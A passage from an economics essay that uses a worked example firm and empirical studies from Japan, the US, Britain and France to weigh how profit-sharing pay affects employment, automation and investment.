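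Pure revenue sharing is the other extreme. Suppose the example firm had no base wage and paid its workers 62.5% of sales, which also comes to 50 each. If machines costing 30 each replaced 40 of them, sales would stay at 8,000 and total pay at 5,000, so the 60 remaining workers would earn 83.3 each. The owners would have 3,000 left. After paying 1,500 for materials and 1,200 for the machines, they would keep 300, down from 1,500. Replacing workers doesn't reduce total pay, so even a machine that cost 1 a year would make the owners worse off unless it also raised sales.

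### When refusing a machine is wasteful

A contract that keeps people in jobs a machine could do more cheaply is wasteful if those people would produce more elsewhere than the machine costs. Suppose a machine uses up 45 worth of resources a year and frees one worker, whose pay elsewhere would equal what they produced there. If the worker could earn 50 elsewhere, installing the machine would add 5 to total output, and refusing 40 such machines would waste 200 a year. If the worker could earn only 30, installing the machine would use up 45 to gain 30, and installing 40 would waste 600 a year.

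The fixed-wage firm installs the machines in both cases. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025) attribute such excessive automation to the gap between the wage and the worker's opportunity cost. A profit share narrows this gap by moving part of the rent, the pay above opportunity cost, out of the base wage. The workers still receive that part, but the owners no longer save it by replacing them.

The ideal base wage would equal the worker's opportunity cost. If the example firm's workers could earn 42 elsewhere, a base wage of 40 is slightly too low, because the owners would refuse a worthwhile machine costing 41. If they could earn only 37, as a 35% rent like the one Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated would imply, a base wage of 40 is still too high. A single base wage also can't be right for everyone, since some of the 40 workers may be able to earn 50 in another job while others could get 30 at most.

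In a 1986 discussion of Weitzman's paper, Robert Hall objected that an economy can stabilise employment too much, because some shocks call for people to change jobs. New machines look like a good example. Weitzman's general answer was that having some people in the wrong jobs costs far less than having people in no job. The example firm's numbers support this. If the 40 workers would all find jobs at 50 straight away, refusing the machines costs 200 a year. If they would all be idle, installing the machines uses up 1,800 a year to do work that those workers were available to do.

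The break-even point lies between those cases. Suppose a displaced worker earns 50 when employed and produces nothing when unemployed. A machine costing 45 is then worth installing only if the worker is out of work less than 10% of the time. (This counts time off as worth nothing, which overstates the loss from unemployment.) Workers with skills that other employers want would easily meet that condition, but an older worker in a town with one large employer might not.

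### What happens when the contract comes up for renewal

The analysis so far has held the base wage and share rate fixed. Weitzman's own theory implies that they adjust in the long run, and that the difference between the profit-sharing and fixed-wage contracts then disappears.

Weitzman's reasoning is that workers can move. If other firms pay 50, the example firm has to offer 50 in total, as a wage, a share or a mixture, and in a competitive labour market it has no reason to offer more. It therefore chooses how many people to employ by comparing what another worker brings in with the full 50, and then sets the wage b and the share θ so that total pay is 50. Any combination that gives workers the going rate can be an equilibrium, and employment is the same in all of them. Weitzman claimed that employment would differ only in the short run, when conditions change while the terms of the contract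 are fixed.

The same goes for machines. Suppose the share contract expires and the owners are again considering machines that cost 45. They now plan to replace 40 workers and write a new contract for the other 60. If the base wage stays at 40, profit before the bonus will be 2,300. The firm needs a bonus pool of only 600 to raise each insider's pay to 50, so it cuts the share rate from 40% to about 26%. The owners keep 1,700, the same as under a fixed wage, and the machines are worth installing after all.

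Owners who expect this may switch to machines before the contract ends. Suppose they must commit to the machines for ten years at 45 each a year. They lose 120 a year until the contract ends and gain 200 a year afterwards. If the contract has three years left, they lose 360 and then gain 1,400 over the other seven. Ignoring interest, they would wait only if the contract had more than about six years left. Weitzman used the same long-run reasoning to answer the charge that profit sharing discourages investment, but that reasoning also weakens the case for profit sharing as a lasting protection for jobs.

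The outcome then depends on whether the insiders would accept the lower share rate. They would each give up 5.3, and the competitive argument assumes they have no power to refuse. If a union could hold the share rate at 40%, the owners would keep refusing the machines. A law that fixed the formula might have the same effect if it also stopped firms from raising the base wage and treating the share as an extra.

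### Nordhaus's objection

The example firm has 100 workers when it switches to the share contract. If it had hired as many as it wanted under the fixed wage, the last worker brings in about 50. That is more than the base wage of 40, so the owners would now like to hire more. If every firm did the same, the economy would have more vacancies than workers, which Weitzman called excess demand for labour. He argued that such an economy could take a sizeable shock before anybody lost a job.

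Nordhaus (1988), in *Can the Share Economy Conquer Stagflation?*, replied that the whole case rests on this permanent excess demand. Using a variety of labour-market models, he concluded that firms under share contracts behave much like firms that pay wages. Blinder's summary of the main objection was that if a firm expanded until the last worker brought in only 40, everyone's pay would fall below the competitive wage, and workers should not be expected to stay.

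In his reply, *Comment on "Can the Share Economy Conquer Stagflation?"*, Weitzman (1988) said that excess demand was only a convenient way of describing the result and restated the argument without it. He imagined two identical kingdoms that live by catching fish in privately owned lakes and selling them at a world price. In Old Lakeland, each lake owner posts a money wage on January 1 and can't change it for a year. In New Lakeland, each owner posts a share of the value of the catch per worker. Workers earn the same in both kingdoms until the price of fish falls in the middle of the year. Owners in Old Lakeland then lay people off because the posted wage is too high. In New Lakeland, pay falls with the price, and the owners keep everyone.

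The parable also applies to machines. If a fishing machine arrives in June, an owner in Old Lakeland will install it wherever it costs less than the posted wage. An owner in New Lakeland has promised the workers a fraction of the catch, so dividing that fraction among fewer people saves the owner nothing. The next January 1, that owner can post a lower share, and the two kingdoms become alike again.

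Nordhaus had also said that, by Weitzman's logic, even a tiny amount of profit sharing would cure unemployment, since the share rate isn't in the hiring rule. Weitzman answered that the more sharing there is, the larger the shock an economy can absorb. Suppose machines cost 55 when the example firm signs a contract with a base wage of 40 and a bonus of 10. Their cost can fall to 40 before the owners replace anyone, compared with 50 under a fixed wage. If the base wage were 49 and the bonus 1, it could fall only to 49, so the contract would make almost no difference.

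Weitzman's reply seems right for a shock that hits all employers while their contracts are fixed. Nordhaus's point about pay is still a problem when only some firms share profit. Suppose the example firm's rivals pay fixed wages, install machines at 45 and pass the whole saving of 200 on to customers. The example firm has to match their 2.5% price cut. Its owners still don't want the machines, which cost more than the base wage. But the bonus pool shrinks from 1,000 to 920, pay falls to 49.2, and the owners' income falls to 1,380. Some workers will leave for jobs that pay 50, and nobody who can get 50 will replace them. As long as the work still brings in more than 45, the owners gain by filling each vacancy with a machine, so the firm automates without laying anyone off.

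### When lower pay makes workers quit

Koford and Miller (1987), in *The Natural Rate in a Share Economy*, included quitting in a model of unemployment. In their model, workers take a job, find out what it is like, and may quit to look for a better one. They are more likely to quit if the firm pays less than others do, and less likely if unemployment is high. The firm has to train a replacement for each worker who quits. Hiring another worker therefore indirectly raises a share firm's training costs, because everyone's bonus shrinks a little and a few more of them leave.

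Firms in Koford and Miller's model choose the share rate as well as the number of workers. Koford and Miller found that wage firms and share firms both hire until the revenue from another worker, minus the cost of replacing people who quit, equals the worker's total pay. Share firms therefore have no unmet demand for labour, and equilibrium unemployment is the same under both systems.

The quits model has no machines, but adding them removes even the short-run difference in the automation threshold. In Weitzman's version, a displaced worker's bonus of 10 passes to the insiders and the owners get nothing for it. In the quits model, better-paid insiders are less likely to leave, which saves the owners training costs. Since the firm has already set pay at the level where another dollar of pay saves exactly a dollar of those costs, the 10 that passes to the insiders is worth 10 to the owners.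 The firm therefore compares the cost of a machine with the full 50, plus whatever it spends on replacing people who quit. This is exact only for the first few jobs a firm automates. If it replaced 40 people at once, the insiders' pay would rise so far that further increases would prevent few extra quits.

How much weight to give this result depends on why firms pay what they do. Weitzman accepted that unemployment is the same under both contracts in some theories, including those in which firms pay above the market rate to stop workers from shirking and those in which unions bargain over the number of jobs as well as pay. He expected profit sharing to lower unemployment if unions bargain over pay alone and managers decide how many people to employ. This case is the closest to the example firm, where the owners decide whether to install machines. In a later model, from *Equilibrium unemployment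 under negotiated profit sharing*, unions and firms bargain over both the base wage and the share rate, and profit sharing reduces unemployment if unions are strong enough and unemployment benefits replace a large enough part of lost pay.

Koford and Miller also looked at what happens after a shock, before firms can change the base wage or the share rate. When demand falls, share firms cut employment by no more than wage firms do, as Weitzman had said. When the number of job seekers suddenly rises, both kinds of firm hire more people, but share firms probably hire fewer of them, because each new worker dilutes the bonus and makes others more likely to quit. Automation adds to the number of job seekers when it displaces workers, so if the model is right, an economy of share firms could be slower to re-employ them.

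## What voluntary profit sharing did to jobs, pay and productivity

Economists can use employment records to test Weitzman's prediction that profit-sharing firms keep more of their workers when sales fall, provided that the bonus moves with profit and replaces part of the wage. They have looked for this effect in Japan, where most regular employees receive bonuses; in American companies that chose to share profit; and in Britain, where the government encouraged profit sharing with a tax break.

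### Japan's twice-yearly bonuses

*Profit Sharing and Gainsharing* (Jones, Kato and Pliskin, 1994) reports that in the 1980s, 97% of Japanese firms with 30 or more employees paid bonuses twice a year, but only about a quarter had a formal profit-sharing plan. The link between bonuses and profit varied widely. Toyota's bonus had been worth about the same number of months' wages every year since 1968. At Okuma, a machine-tool maker, the bonus ranged from two to nine months' pay.

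Weitzman's estimate that about 3% of Japanese pay behaved like a true profit share was based on national figures for bonuses and profits, and didn't show whether bonuses affected hiring. *Bonuses and Employment in Japan* (1986) tested this with yearly figures from 1958 to 1983 for the whole economy, manufacturing and several individual industries. Freeman and Weitzman related employment to total pay and to the bonus, allowing for output and the previous year's employment. If employers treat a yen of bonus like a yen of wages, employment should depend on total pay and not on how much of it is bonus.

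In manufacturing, 10% higher total pay went with about 3.5% less employment if the bonus was held constant, while a 10% larger bonus went with 2% more employment if total pay was held constant. The result was weaker elsewhere, and for the economy as a whole the separate effect of the bonus was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Good years could produce both large bonuses and more jobs, so Freeman and Weitzman also looked at which came first. In manufacturing, larger bonuses tended to come before higher employment, but not the reverse. This counts against the simplest version of this objection. But a firm that expects more orders might raise the bonus now and hire later, which would produce the same sequence.

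The effect also looks suspiciously large. Bonuses were about a quarter of pay, so raising them by 10% while keeping total pay the same moves 2.5% of pay from wages to bonuses. Freeman and Weitzman estimated that only about a tenth of the bonus varied with profit. The cost of employing another worker would therefore fall by about 0.25%, and under their assumptions for the whole economy, employment would rise by at most 0.25%, but they found a rise of 2%. Most of the correlation probably reflects something other than cheaper labour.

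They estimated a more modest effect for the whole economy. With about 2.5% of pay acting as a profit share, employment was between 1% and 2.5% higher by their calculation than it would have been under fixed wages. They thought ordinary wage restraint had mattered more in the worst crisis of the period. Base wages rose by 33% in the spring of 1974, after the first oil shock, but by only 13% the next year, when government officials, employers and union leaders all urged restraint.

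In his comment on Weitzman's paper, Cooper also pointed out that pay can follow profit without any sharing contract. He found that changes in profits and weekly earnings were also strongly correlated in American manufacturing from 1963 to 1984, although the United States is not a share economy. He suggested checking whether Japanese bonuses responded to *unexpected* profits, since a bonus that firms and unions negotiate around a profit forecast gives no protection when the forecast is wrong.

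The economist Sushil Wadhwani accepted that the bonuses partly followed profits but doubted that they explained Japan's low unemployment. According to Dyke's *Profit-Related Pay*, Wadhwani put more weight on government subsidies for regular workers who were temporarily idle, and on part-time workers who lost their jobs but didn't appear in the unemployment figures. He also argued that in recessions firms kept workers they couldn't use profitably, whereas in Weitzman's theory the workers firms keep are still profitable.

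### American companies in a downturn

Company records allow a closer test than national figures because researchers can compare firms that share profit with firms in the same industry that don't. Kruse (1993), in *Profit Sharing*, surveyed 500 publicly traded American companies, half of which shared profit with employees below top management. Kruse tried to match these with non-sharing companies in the same industries, and combined the survey with financial records from 1970 to 1991.

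After companies adopted profit sharing, they tended to cut fewer jobs when demand fell than they had before. The difference was clearest where the profit share seemed to replace some regular pay, as the theory predicts. But Kruse could not rule out chance for most of the estimates.

The result also depended on which firms and which shocks Kruse examined. As Jones and colleagues describe it, firms that adopted profit sharing during the study cut employment less than fixed-wage firms when national output fell, but firms that had adopted it earlier did not. Kruse also found no clear difference between profit-sharing and fixed-wage firms when he measured the shock by a fall in the company's own sales. That measure is flawed because a profit-sharing firm that cuts its prices to keep its workers busy may prevent part of the fall in sales.

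Other researchers found even less. Wadhwani and Wall found that profit sharing made no difference to how British firms responded to changes in their industry's output. Bell and Neumark found slightly steadier employment in American firms with profit sharing, but the difference was not statistically significant. Chelius and Smith found that, among small American firms whose sales had fallen, employment fell 4% less in those that shared profit. But the gap was the same whether sales had fallen a little or a lot. If the bonus had been absorbing the shock, the gap would probably have been larger where sales fell more.

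The weak results may be partly due to the plans themselves. About half of the profit-sharing plans in Kruse's sample put the money into workers' deferred accounts, usually for retirement, instead of paying it in cash. Some American plans called "profit sharing" made contributions that didn't depend on profit. Including such plans would hide some of the effect of a real profit share. The results therefore don't refute Weitzman's theory, but they give workers little reason to expect that an ordinary company plan will protect their jobs.

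### Britain's tax relief

Nigel Lawson, Britain's Chancellor of the Exchequer, took up Weitzman's idea in 1986. He hoped that if a significant part of pay rose and fell with profit, firms would face less pressure to lay people off when business was slack. An early version of the plan used 20% as an example of how much pay would be linked to profit, and required schemes to last three years. Employers and industrial relations experts widely considered this unworkable.

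The tax relief that Lawson announced in 1987 required much less. Under the terms Dyke describes, half of an employee's profit-related pay would be free of income tax, up to a ceiling of 20% of pay or £3,000, whichever was lower. A scheme had to link pay to audited profits and cover at least 80% of the eligible staff, but it could exclude new recruits. It had to last only one year, and only 5% of pay had to depend on profit. Dyke noted that firms could turn ordinary annual pay rises into profit-related pay, which might then reach 20% of total pay within three or four years.

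Lawson did not achieve his purpose because the pay that firms converted from wages into profit shares hardly varied. Relabelling wages was not itself the problem, since a firm that converts a fifth of its wages into a real profit share is doing what the hiring theory requires.

The Labour MP Dawn Primarolo told the Commons in January 1997 that employers typically guaranteed 80–90% of the profit-related part of pay (Hansard, 1997). At the example firm, such a guarantee would leave only 1 or 2 of the 10 in bonus at risk. The effective base wage would be 48 or 49, too close to the fixed wage of 50 to make much difference to automation.

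Some employers removed even that small risk. National Westminster Bank told its staff that if profits fell far short, it would cancel the scheme and put them back on their original salaries. Under "salary sacrifice" schemes, employees gave up part of their salary for profit-related pay and split the tax saving with the employer. Barclays took 60% of the saving, about £30 million, and its employees got £20 million. Primarolo suggested that so few schemes exposed workers to real risk because, in effect, 80% of employees had to vote for them.

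She also quoted Ernst & Young's estimate that 75% of schemes abused the relief's objectives. Primarolo was attacking the government and didn't explain how the firm had reached that figure, so it deserves some caution. The banks' letters to their own staff are stronger evidence, as is a 1995 study for the Treasury, the Inland Revenue and the Department of Employment. According to Primarolo, the study concluded that the relief had spread profit-related pay because companies and employees were sharing the tax saving, and it offered no conclusive evidence that better economic performance justified the cost.

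By then the cost was rising quickly. According to a written answer in Hansard (1997), the tax relief on schemes registered between September 1996 and the end of January 1997 was £1.1 billion. Primarolo put the total cost over the previous ten years at £4 billion. *Profit-related pay* (Outram, 1997) quotes an adviser who called it "the greatest tax wheeze of a generation".

Kenneth Clarke, a later Chancellor from Lawson's party, announced the end of the relief in November 1996. He presented it as a temporary measure that had succeeded, with more than 3.7 million people in schemes (Hansard, 1996). But he said he could no longer justify the rising cost to the 22 million taxpayers outside them, or a system in which people with the same earnings paid different amounts of tax. The ceiling, by then £4,000, would stay until 1998 and then fall in stages until the relief ended in 2000. Ending the relief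 would save £2 billion a year, according to Cicutti (1996) in *Budget Special*.

Two British studies from before the tax relief are more informative about hiring. Estrin and Wilson studied 52 engineering and metalworking firms from 1978 to 1982. The 21 that shared profit employed 13% more people than otherwise similar firms and paid them 4% less. Blanchflower and Oswald doubted that profit sharing was the cause, because bonuses were typically only 3% of pay. They seem right, since such a small bonus can hardly explain 13% more jobs.

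Estrin also studied the John Lewis Partnership, a department-store group owned by its staff, where the bonus was about 20% of pay. Higher wages went with fewer jobs, but the bonus had no measurable effect on employment, which fits Weitzman's hiring rule. But John Lewis's hiring decisions didn't differ significantly from those of Tesco or Marks & Spencer. Its wages before the bonus were about 7% above the average for large stores, so the bonus hadn't made its labour cheap.

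### On top of the wage or in place of it

At John Lewis the bonus came on top of a good wage, but a firm can also cut the wage and pay a bonus worth more than the cut. If the example firm cut the wage from 50 to 45 and added a bonus of 8, workers would earn 53 and the firm would not replace a worker with a machine that cost more than 45. The owners would initially make 300 a year less, so they would want something in return, such as higher productivity.

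Kruse found that companies that had shared profit for a long time generally paid well above their industry's average, so their profit shares were unlikely to be replacing wages. In companies that adopted profit sharing during the study, total pay rose slightly, but by less than the typical profit share, so some of that share had apparently replaced pay that workers would otherwise have received.

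In Canadian data, the link between profit sharing and earnings depended on whether the workplace paid high or low wages. IZA World of Labor's *Profit sharing* describes a study that used a national survey of workplaces and their employees. The researchers identified workplaces that had no profit sharing in 1999 but had adopted it by 2001, and followed earnings until 2006. In high-wage workplaces, adoption went with higher total earnings. In low-wage workplaces, employees with profit sharing earned less in 2002 than employees of similar workplaces without it, and about the same in 2003 and 2004. Their earnings picked up only in 2005 and 2006.

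IZA World of Labor suggests that high-wage employers use profit sharing to attract and keep skilled workers, while low-wage employers use it to replace fixed pay. If so, the contracts most likely to discourage layoffs and automation expose workers to more risk without paying them more, at least for the first three years. The workers who gain most from profit sharing may get little job protection from it.

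### Productivity and the firms that choose to share

Profit sharing has a better record on productivity than on job stability. Jones and colleagues cite a review by Weitzman and Kruse in which the median estimate was a 4.4% gain, with half the estimates falling between 2.5% and 11%. Kruse's own study found that productivity rose by 3.5–5% when companies adopted profit sharing, then stayed at that level. The gains were larger in small companies and under plans that paid cash. Plans that provided less than 4% of total pay had no effect. Pérotin and Robinson, drawing on studies from more than 20 countries, found that the effect of sharing profit or ownership was positive or neutral.

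If the example firm's workers produced 4.4% more and the firm could sell the extra output at the same price, revenue after materials would rise by about 290 a year. If the firm couldn't sell more, it could make the same goods with four fewer workers. A rise in productivity can therefore threaten some of the jobs that the lower base wage is meant to protect.

Profit sharing seems to raise productivity more where staff work in teams. In another Canadian study that IZA World of Labor reviews, productivity grew substantially over both three and five years in workplaces that adopted profit sharing and used teams, but did not grow significantly in those that adopted it without teams. One explanation is that team members can see when a colleague is slacking and have a reason to object.

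Firms choose whether to share profit, which complicates all of these estimates. Kruse found that companies were more likely to adopt profit sharing when their profit margins and stock prices had been rising, so good performance may be a cause of profit sharing as well as a result. Comparing a company with itself before and after adoption removes the effect of differences that never change, such as consistently good management, but not the effect of other changes made around the same time. If new managers reorganise a factory and introduce a bonus in the same year, researchers may attribute gains from the reorganisation to the bonus.

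Studies of job stability have the same difficulty, and the error could go either way. A company with growing orders can easily persuade workers to accept a share of profit, and would have laid off few people under any contract. But companies with unstable sales have the most to gain from flexible pay. If many of them adopt profit sharing, profit sharing will look worse at protecting jobs than it is.

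In Reizer (2025), a simple comparison understated the benefit of bonuses. Firms that paid bonuses to 10 percentage points more of their employees were 3–5% more productive. The estimated effect rose to 7–14% when Reizer used an instrument, a variable meant to shift the use of bonuses without affecting productivity in any other way. The study covered bonuses of every kind, so these figures don't carry over to profit sharing. Still, they are a reason not to assume that selection always makes profit sharing look better than it is.

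### Evidence on machines

There is little direct evidence on whether profit-sharing firms automate more or less. The usual productivity studies can't provide it because they compare firms with the same amounts of labour and capital. Jones and colleagues point out that if profit sharing made a company invest less, this method would miss the output lost from having fewer machines. It would also miss automation. If the example firm replaced 40 workers, the method would compare it with other firms that had 60 workers and similar equipment, not with itself before the change. Jones and colleagues said economists had done even less statistical work on investment.

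A few studies have tested whether profit sharing works better in firms with a lot of machinery, with conflicting results. In British footwear firms, the productivity gain was smaller where there was more capital per worker. Wadhwani and Wall found that extra capital added more to output in profit-sharing firms than in other firms. That would fit Babbage's hope that workers with a stake in the profit would give new machinery a fair trial, but it doesn't show how they treated any particular machine. Two other British studies found no clear relation between capital and the effect of profit sharing.

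If workers can bargain for part of the return on an investment after the owners have paid for it, the owners may decide not to invest. Hashimoto, writing in Japan's *Public Policy Review*, cites a 2014 study by Card and colleagues that used matched records of Italian firms and workers and found no evidence that this happened. This evidence is indirect, because the study concerned workers who shared in their firm's economic rent, not formal profit-sharing plans. Its result for investment in general also may not hold for machines that replace people.

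Some employers have limited workers' share of the gains from new equipment. *Gainsharing* pays workers part of the money a plant saves by using labour more productively. Under Improshare, an American version, workers get half of the savings from their own greater effort but only 10% of the savings from capital spending, and owners keep the rest. If the example firm saved 800 with its machines, workers would receive 80, compared with the 560 that the insiders gain under the share contract. The split suggests that the designers of Improshare worried about discouraging investment, though it doesn't show that equal sharing would have discouraged it.

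It is even harder to judge whether workers with a profit share resist machines less. Part of the productivity gain could come from their cooperation in adopting new equipment, but Kruse found very little evidence on how profit sharing raises productivity. A convincing test would track firms' machine purchases and their workers' reactions after a change in the pay contract that was unrelated to the machines. Britain's tax relief might have provided such a test if employers had made more of workers' pay depend on profits.

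## How the definition of profit affects investment, and what France's law shows

A profit-sharing firm weighs a machine's cost against the base wage only if it deducts that cost before calculating the bonus pool. Without the deduction, the owners bear the machine's full cost but share the savings with workers, so they buy fewer machines. The definition of profit can therefore matter as much as the share rate. France has required larger firms to share profit under a single formula since 1967. When the law changed which firms had to comply, economists could test its effects in a way that Britain's tax relief had not allowed.

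### The sharecropping objection

A sharecropper pays the landlord a fraction of the harvest instead of a fixed rent. Suppose the fraction is half, and fertiliser costing 60 would raise the value of the harvest by 100. The tenant would spend 60 to keep 50, so he doesn't buy it, although he and the landlord together would gain 40. Weitzman listed the same problem among the main objections to profit sharing, that capitalists will buy too little if they have to share the return on whatever they buy.

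Under gross profit sharing, the owners of the example firm are in the tenant's position. They keep

(1 − θ) × (R − bL) − mM

When a machine replaces a worker, the firm saves the base wage of 40. If profit is shared before the machine's cost is deducted, a share rate of 40% puts 16 of that saving into the workers' pool and leaves the owners 24, so they refuse a machine costing 30. Under net sharing, which deducts the cost first, profit rises by 10. The workers get 4 and the owners 6, so the owners buy the machine. The workers in effect pay 12 of the 30, because they receive 4 instead of 16.

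If the firm replaced all 40 workers under gross sharing, the owners' income would fall from 1,500 to 1,260. The pool would rise to 1,640 and each insider's pay to 67.3, so the 60 insiders would gain 1,040 in total while the owners lost 240. Both groups could gain if the insiders helped pay for the machines. Net sharing is a bargain of this kind made in advance, though the other 40 workers would be better off without it.

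Gross sharing may protect jobs, but it can also block machines that threaten none. Suppose a machine costs 30, replaces no one and adds 45 to revenue after materials. The owners would keep only 27 of the 45, so they would refuse this machine too. Workers who wanted to protect jobs would do better with net sharing and a lower base wage. With a base wage of 24 and a share rate of about 63%, pay would still start at 50. The owners would still refuse to replace a worker with a machine costing 30, but they would buy the machine that raises revenue.

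### Which costs the firm deducts

Net sharing is simple when the firm rents its machines, because it deducts the rent from profit each year. If it buys a machine, it has to decide when to deduct the price.

*Cash-flow sharing* deducts a machine's whole price from the shared profit in the year the firm pays it. Suppose workers receive 40% of profit, and a machine costs 240 and saves 40 a year in base pay. Workers bear 96 of the price and owners 144, and owners receive 24 of the 40 saved each year. Because owners put in 60% of the money and receive 60% of the return, sharing doesn't affect whether the machine is worth buying.

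The difficulty comes in the year of purchase, when forty such machines would cost 9,600 and the example firm would have only 4,100 left after materials and base pay. The workers' 40% share of the 5,500 shortfall would be 2,200, which they can hardly be asked to hand over. If the firm carried the deficit forward, the insiders would get no bonus for two years, even ignoring interest. Anyone who left at that point would have helped pay for machines that raised other people's bonuses.

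Ordinary accounts spread the machine's price over its life as depreciation. They also deduct interest on borrowed money, but not the return that owners could have earned on their own money. Suppose the machine loses a tenth of its price each year and money earns 5% elsewhere. In its first year the machine costs 24 in depreciation and 12 in interest or forgone return. The total of 36 is less than the base wage of 40 that it saves. If the firm borrows the 240, its accounts deduct the full 36 and the owners gain. If the owners use their own money, the accounts deduct only 24, so profit rises by 16. The owners keep 9.6 of that, which is less than the 12 they gave up, so the machine is worth buying only if the firm borrows.

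*Excess-profit sharing* removes this difference by deducting a normal return on the owners' capital before dividing what is left. If the allowance is 5% and the owners need 5%, they will again buy any machine whose full cost is below the base wage. Here are the thresholds for the example firm, with a base wage of 40 and a share rate of 40%:

| Profit the firm shares | Owners replace a worker if the machine's full yearly cost is below |
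|---|---|
| Gross profit | 24 |
| Accounting profit, machine bought with owners' money | 32.7 |
| Accounting profit, machine rented or bought with a loan | 40 |
| Cash flow | 40 |
| Profit above a normal return | 40 |

The last threshold is correct only if the allowance matches the return owners need. If they needed 10% on their money and the contract allowed 5%, the threshold would drop to about 34.

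Pedersen (1988), in *Profit Sharing, Employment and Investment*, compared gross and cash-flow sharing in a model of a whole economy. With workers' pay held constant, gross sharing led to less capital in the long run than a wage system did. Production and employment could end up higher or lower, presumably because cheaper labour encourages hiring while having fewer machines makes each worker less productive. Cash-flow sharing removed this bias against investment, and capital, production and employment were all higher than under wages.

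Neither arrangement was a *Pareto improvement*, a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. So even a well-designed definition of profit doesn't guarantee that both workers and owners will agree to the switch.

### Contracts that change during a machine's life

Weitzman replied that the classical economists had in mind contracts whose terms never change. He argued that because pay terms adjust in the long run, as in his theory of hiring, owners under either system invest until another unit of capital earns just the rate of interest.

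Suppose the example firm has a gross-sharing contract with three years left, and machines costing 30 a year that last for ten. The owners lose 6 a year on each machine until the contract ends. If a new contract then returns total pay to 50, they gain 20 a year for the remaining seven years. They would refuse the machines only if the contract had nearly eight years or more left. But the insiders would have to accept a cut in total pay from 67 to 50, which is a lot to ask when their employer has just become more profitable.

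Weitzman also thought the cost of capital was probably the less important consideration. If profit sharing kept the economy near full employment, firms would be surer of selling their output and so would invest more. Governments could also use tax credits to offset any remaining disincentive. The full-employment argument depends on profit sharing steadying employment, and the evidence for that from American and British companies was weak.

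A profit-sharing formula set by law is close to the unchangeable contract that the classical economists feared. The firm can't lower the share rate when the contract comes up for renewal, so it can adjust only wages.

### How accounting choices can shrink the pool

Deducting costs protects investment but gives owners a reason to exaggerate those costs. Suppose the owners of the example firm also own a company that licenses software to it, and they raise the licence fee by 500 a year. Under the share contract, profit before the bonus falls from 2,500 to 2,000, and the bonus pool falls from 1,000 to 800. The owners collect the 500 through the other company and gain 200 overall.

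Depreciation affects how much of the bonus pool falls in each year. If the firm writes off a machine over five years instead of ten, the early bonuses are smaller and the later ones larger, so workers who leave early receive less. Gross sharing is harder to manipulate because it allows fewer deductions. No definition of profit both avoids affecting investment and prevents disputes over the amount, and Korean chip makers and their workers have disagreed over which measure to use.

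### The French formula

On 17 August 1967, Charles de Gaulle signed the French order on compulsory profit sharing, called *participation*. According to Nimier-David, Sraer and Thesmar's *The Effects of Mandatory Profit-Sharing on Workers and Firms* (2023), French firms were then investing heavily in new equipment because the common market was about to expose them to more foreign competition. They lacked outside finance and raised some of the money by holding down wages. *Participation* was meant to let workers benefit from that investment without draining the firms' cash.

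The leaflet that the Ministère de l'Économie (2023) gives employers states the minimum pool as

pool = ½ × (B − 5% × C) × S / V

Under Article L3324-1 of the French Labour Code, B is taxable profit minus the tax on it. C is equity (the owners' capital in the firm), S is wages and V is value added. A firm may use another formula only if workers get at least as much.

Lawmakers chose the 5% as a fair return to shareholders. They divided the remainder in half, then multiplied the workers' half by the labour share to reflect labour's contribution to production. For the median firm in Nimier-David and colleagues' data, wages were 52% of value added, profit was 12% of equity and the tax rate was 37%. The formula would give workers at such a firm about 9.5% of pre-tax profit. Among firms that owed anything, the actual average after 1991 was 10.5%.

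Firms usually divide the pool in proportion to wages. Workers who leave the money invested for five years pay no income tax on it, and until 2009 employers paid no payroll tax on it. In 2019, 5.3 million workers received an average of €1,499 from the scheme, or about 3.8% of their wages.

The order first covered firms with more than 100 employees. In late 1990 parliament lowered the threshold to 50, effective from 1991. Today, according to the Ministère du Travail (2024), the duty applies to firms that have averaged at least 50 employees in each of the last five years. Under *Loi n° 2023-1107 du 29 novembre 2023* (Journal officiel, 2023), France is also running a five-year trial for firms with at least 11 employees that have made a profit three years in a row. The law also orders a report on possible changes to the formula.

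### Firms that stopped at 99 employees

Nimier-David and colleagues (*Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2026) found that before the reform, there were 22.3% more firms with 95 to 99 employees, just under the old threshold of 100, than the later distribution of firm sizes would predict. The excess disappeared once the threshold moved to 50. No other French regulation began at 100 employees, so the profit-sharing requirement is the likely cause.

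This is good evidence that owners regarded the scheme as a cost. If they could have recovered the money through lower wages, tax savings or harder work, they would have had no reason to avoid it. Firms below the threshold could adopt the scheme voluntarily and get the same tax advantages, but few did.

Some of these firms might have employed more people than they reported. Nimier-David and colleagues tested this in three ways. Firms hiding employees should have shown unusually high wages per reported employee, but these firms didn't. Their reported headcounts were also close to those in payroll-tax records. And firms just below the threshold were more profitable than those just above it, as one would expect if the firms with the most to lose were limiting employment to stay below it. If these firms really did employ fewer people, rather than just reporting fewer, the threshold reduced employment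 at the affected firms by up to 1.67%.

A firm that stops hiring at 99 workers to stay below a size threshold can still expand by buying machines. In the model that Nimier-David and colleagues used, firms at the limit do this by holding employment fixed and choosing the amount of capital that suits that number of workers. A size threshold can therefore push a growing firm towards machines even if the profit-sharing formula doesn't.

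### How the researchers isolated the effect of the law

The main analysis used a *difference-in-differences* design, which compares the change in an affected group with the change over the same period in groups that the reform did not affect. The affected firms had 55 to 85 employees in both 1989 and 1990. One comparison group had 35 to 45 employees and was too small to be covered before or after the reform. The other had 120 to 300 and was mostly covered throughout. The data ran from 1985 to 1997 and included 11,374 firms.

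France was in recession in 1992 and 1993, and a recession can affect small and large firms differently. Comparing the affected firms with both smaller and larger firms makes it less likely that an effect of size would be mistaken for an effect of the law. All three groups had followed similar trends before 1991. The researchers left out firms close to either threshold because some had chosen their size to avoid sharing profits.

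Some firms in the affected group paid no bonus because they shrank below 50 employees or had no excess profit. The proportion of firms sharing profit rose from about 10% to 40%, or to about 65% among those with excess profit. Nimier-David and colleagues therefore report both the average change across the whole group and an estimate for firms that shared profit because of the reform. The second is larger because the first averages in firms that paid nothing.

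### Who paid and who gained

The estimates for firms that shared profit because of the reform, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from the study's standard errors, are:

| Fraction of value added going to | Change in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Wages alone | +0.5 | −0.5 to +1.5 |
| Wages and profit share together | +1.8 | +0.8 to +2.8 |
| Owners' net profit | −1.4 | −2.4 to −0.3 |
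| Corporate income tax | −0.4 | −0.8 to 0.0 |

Owners paid about 77% of the cost. The government bore the rest, because firms deduct the bonus from taxable profit. The intervals are wide, but they rule out firms recovering the whole bonus through lower wages.

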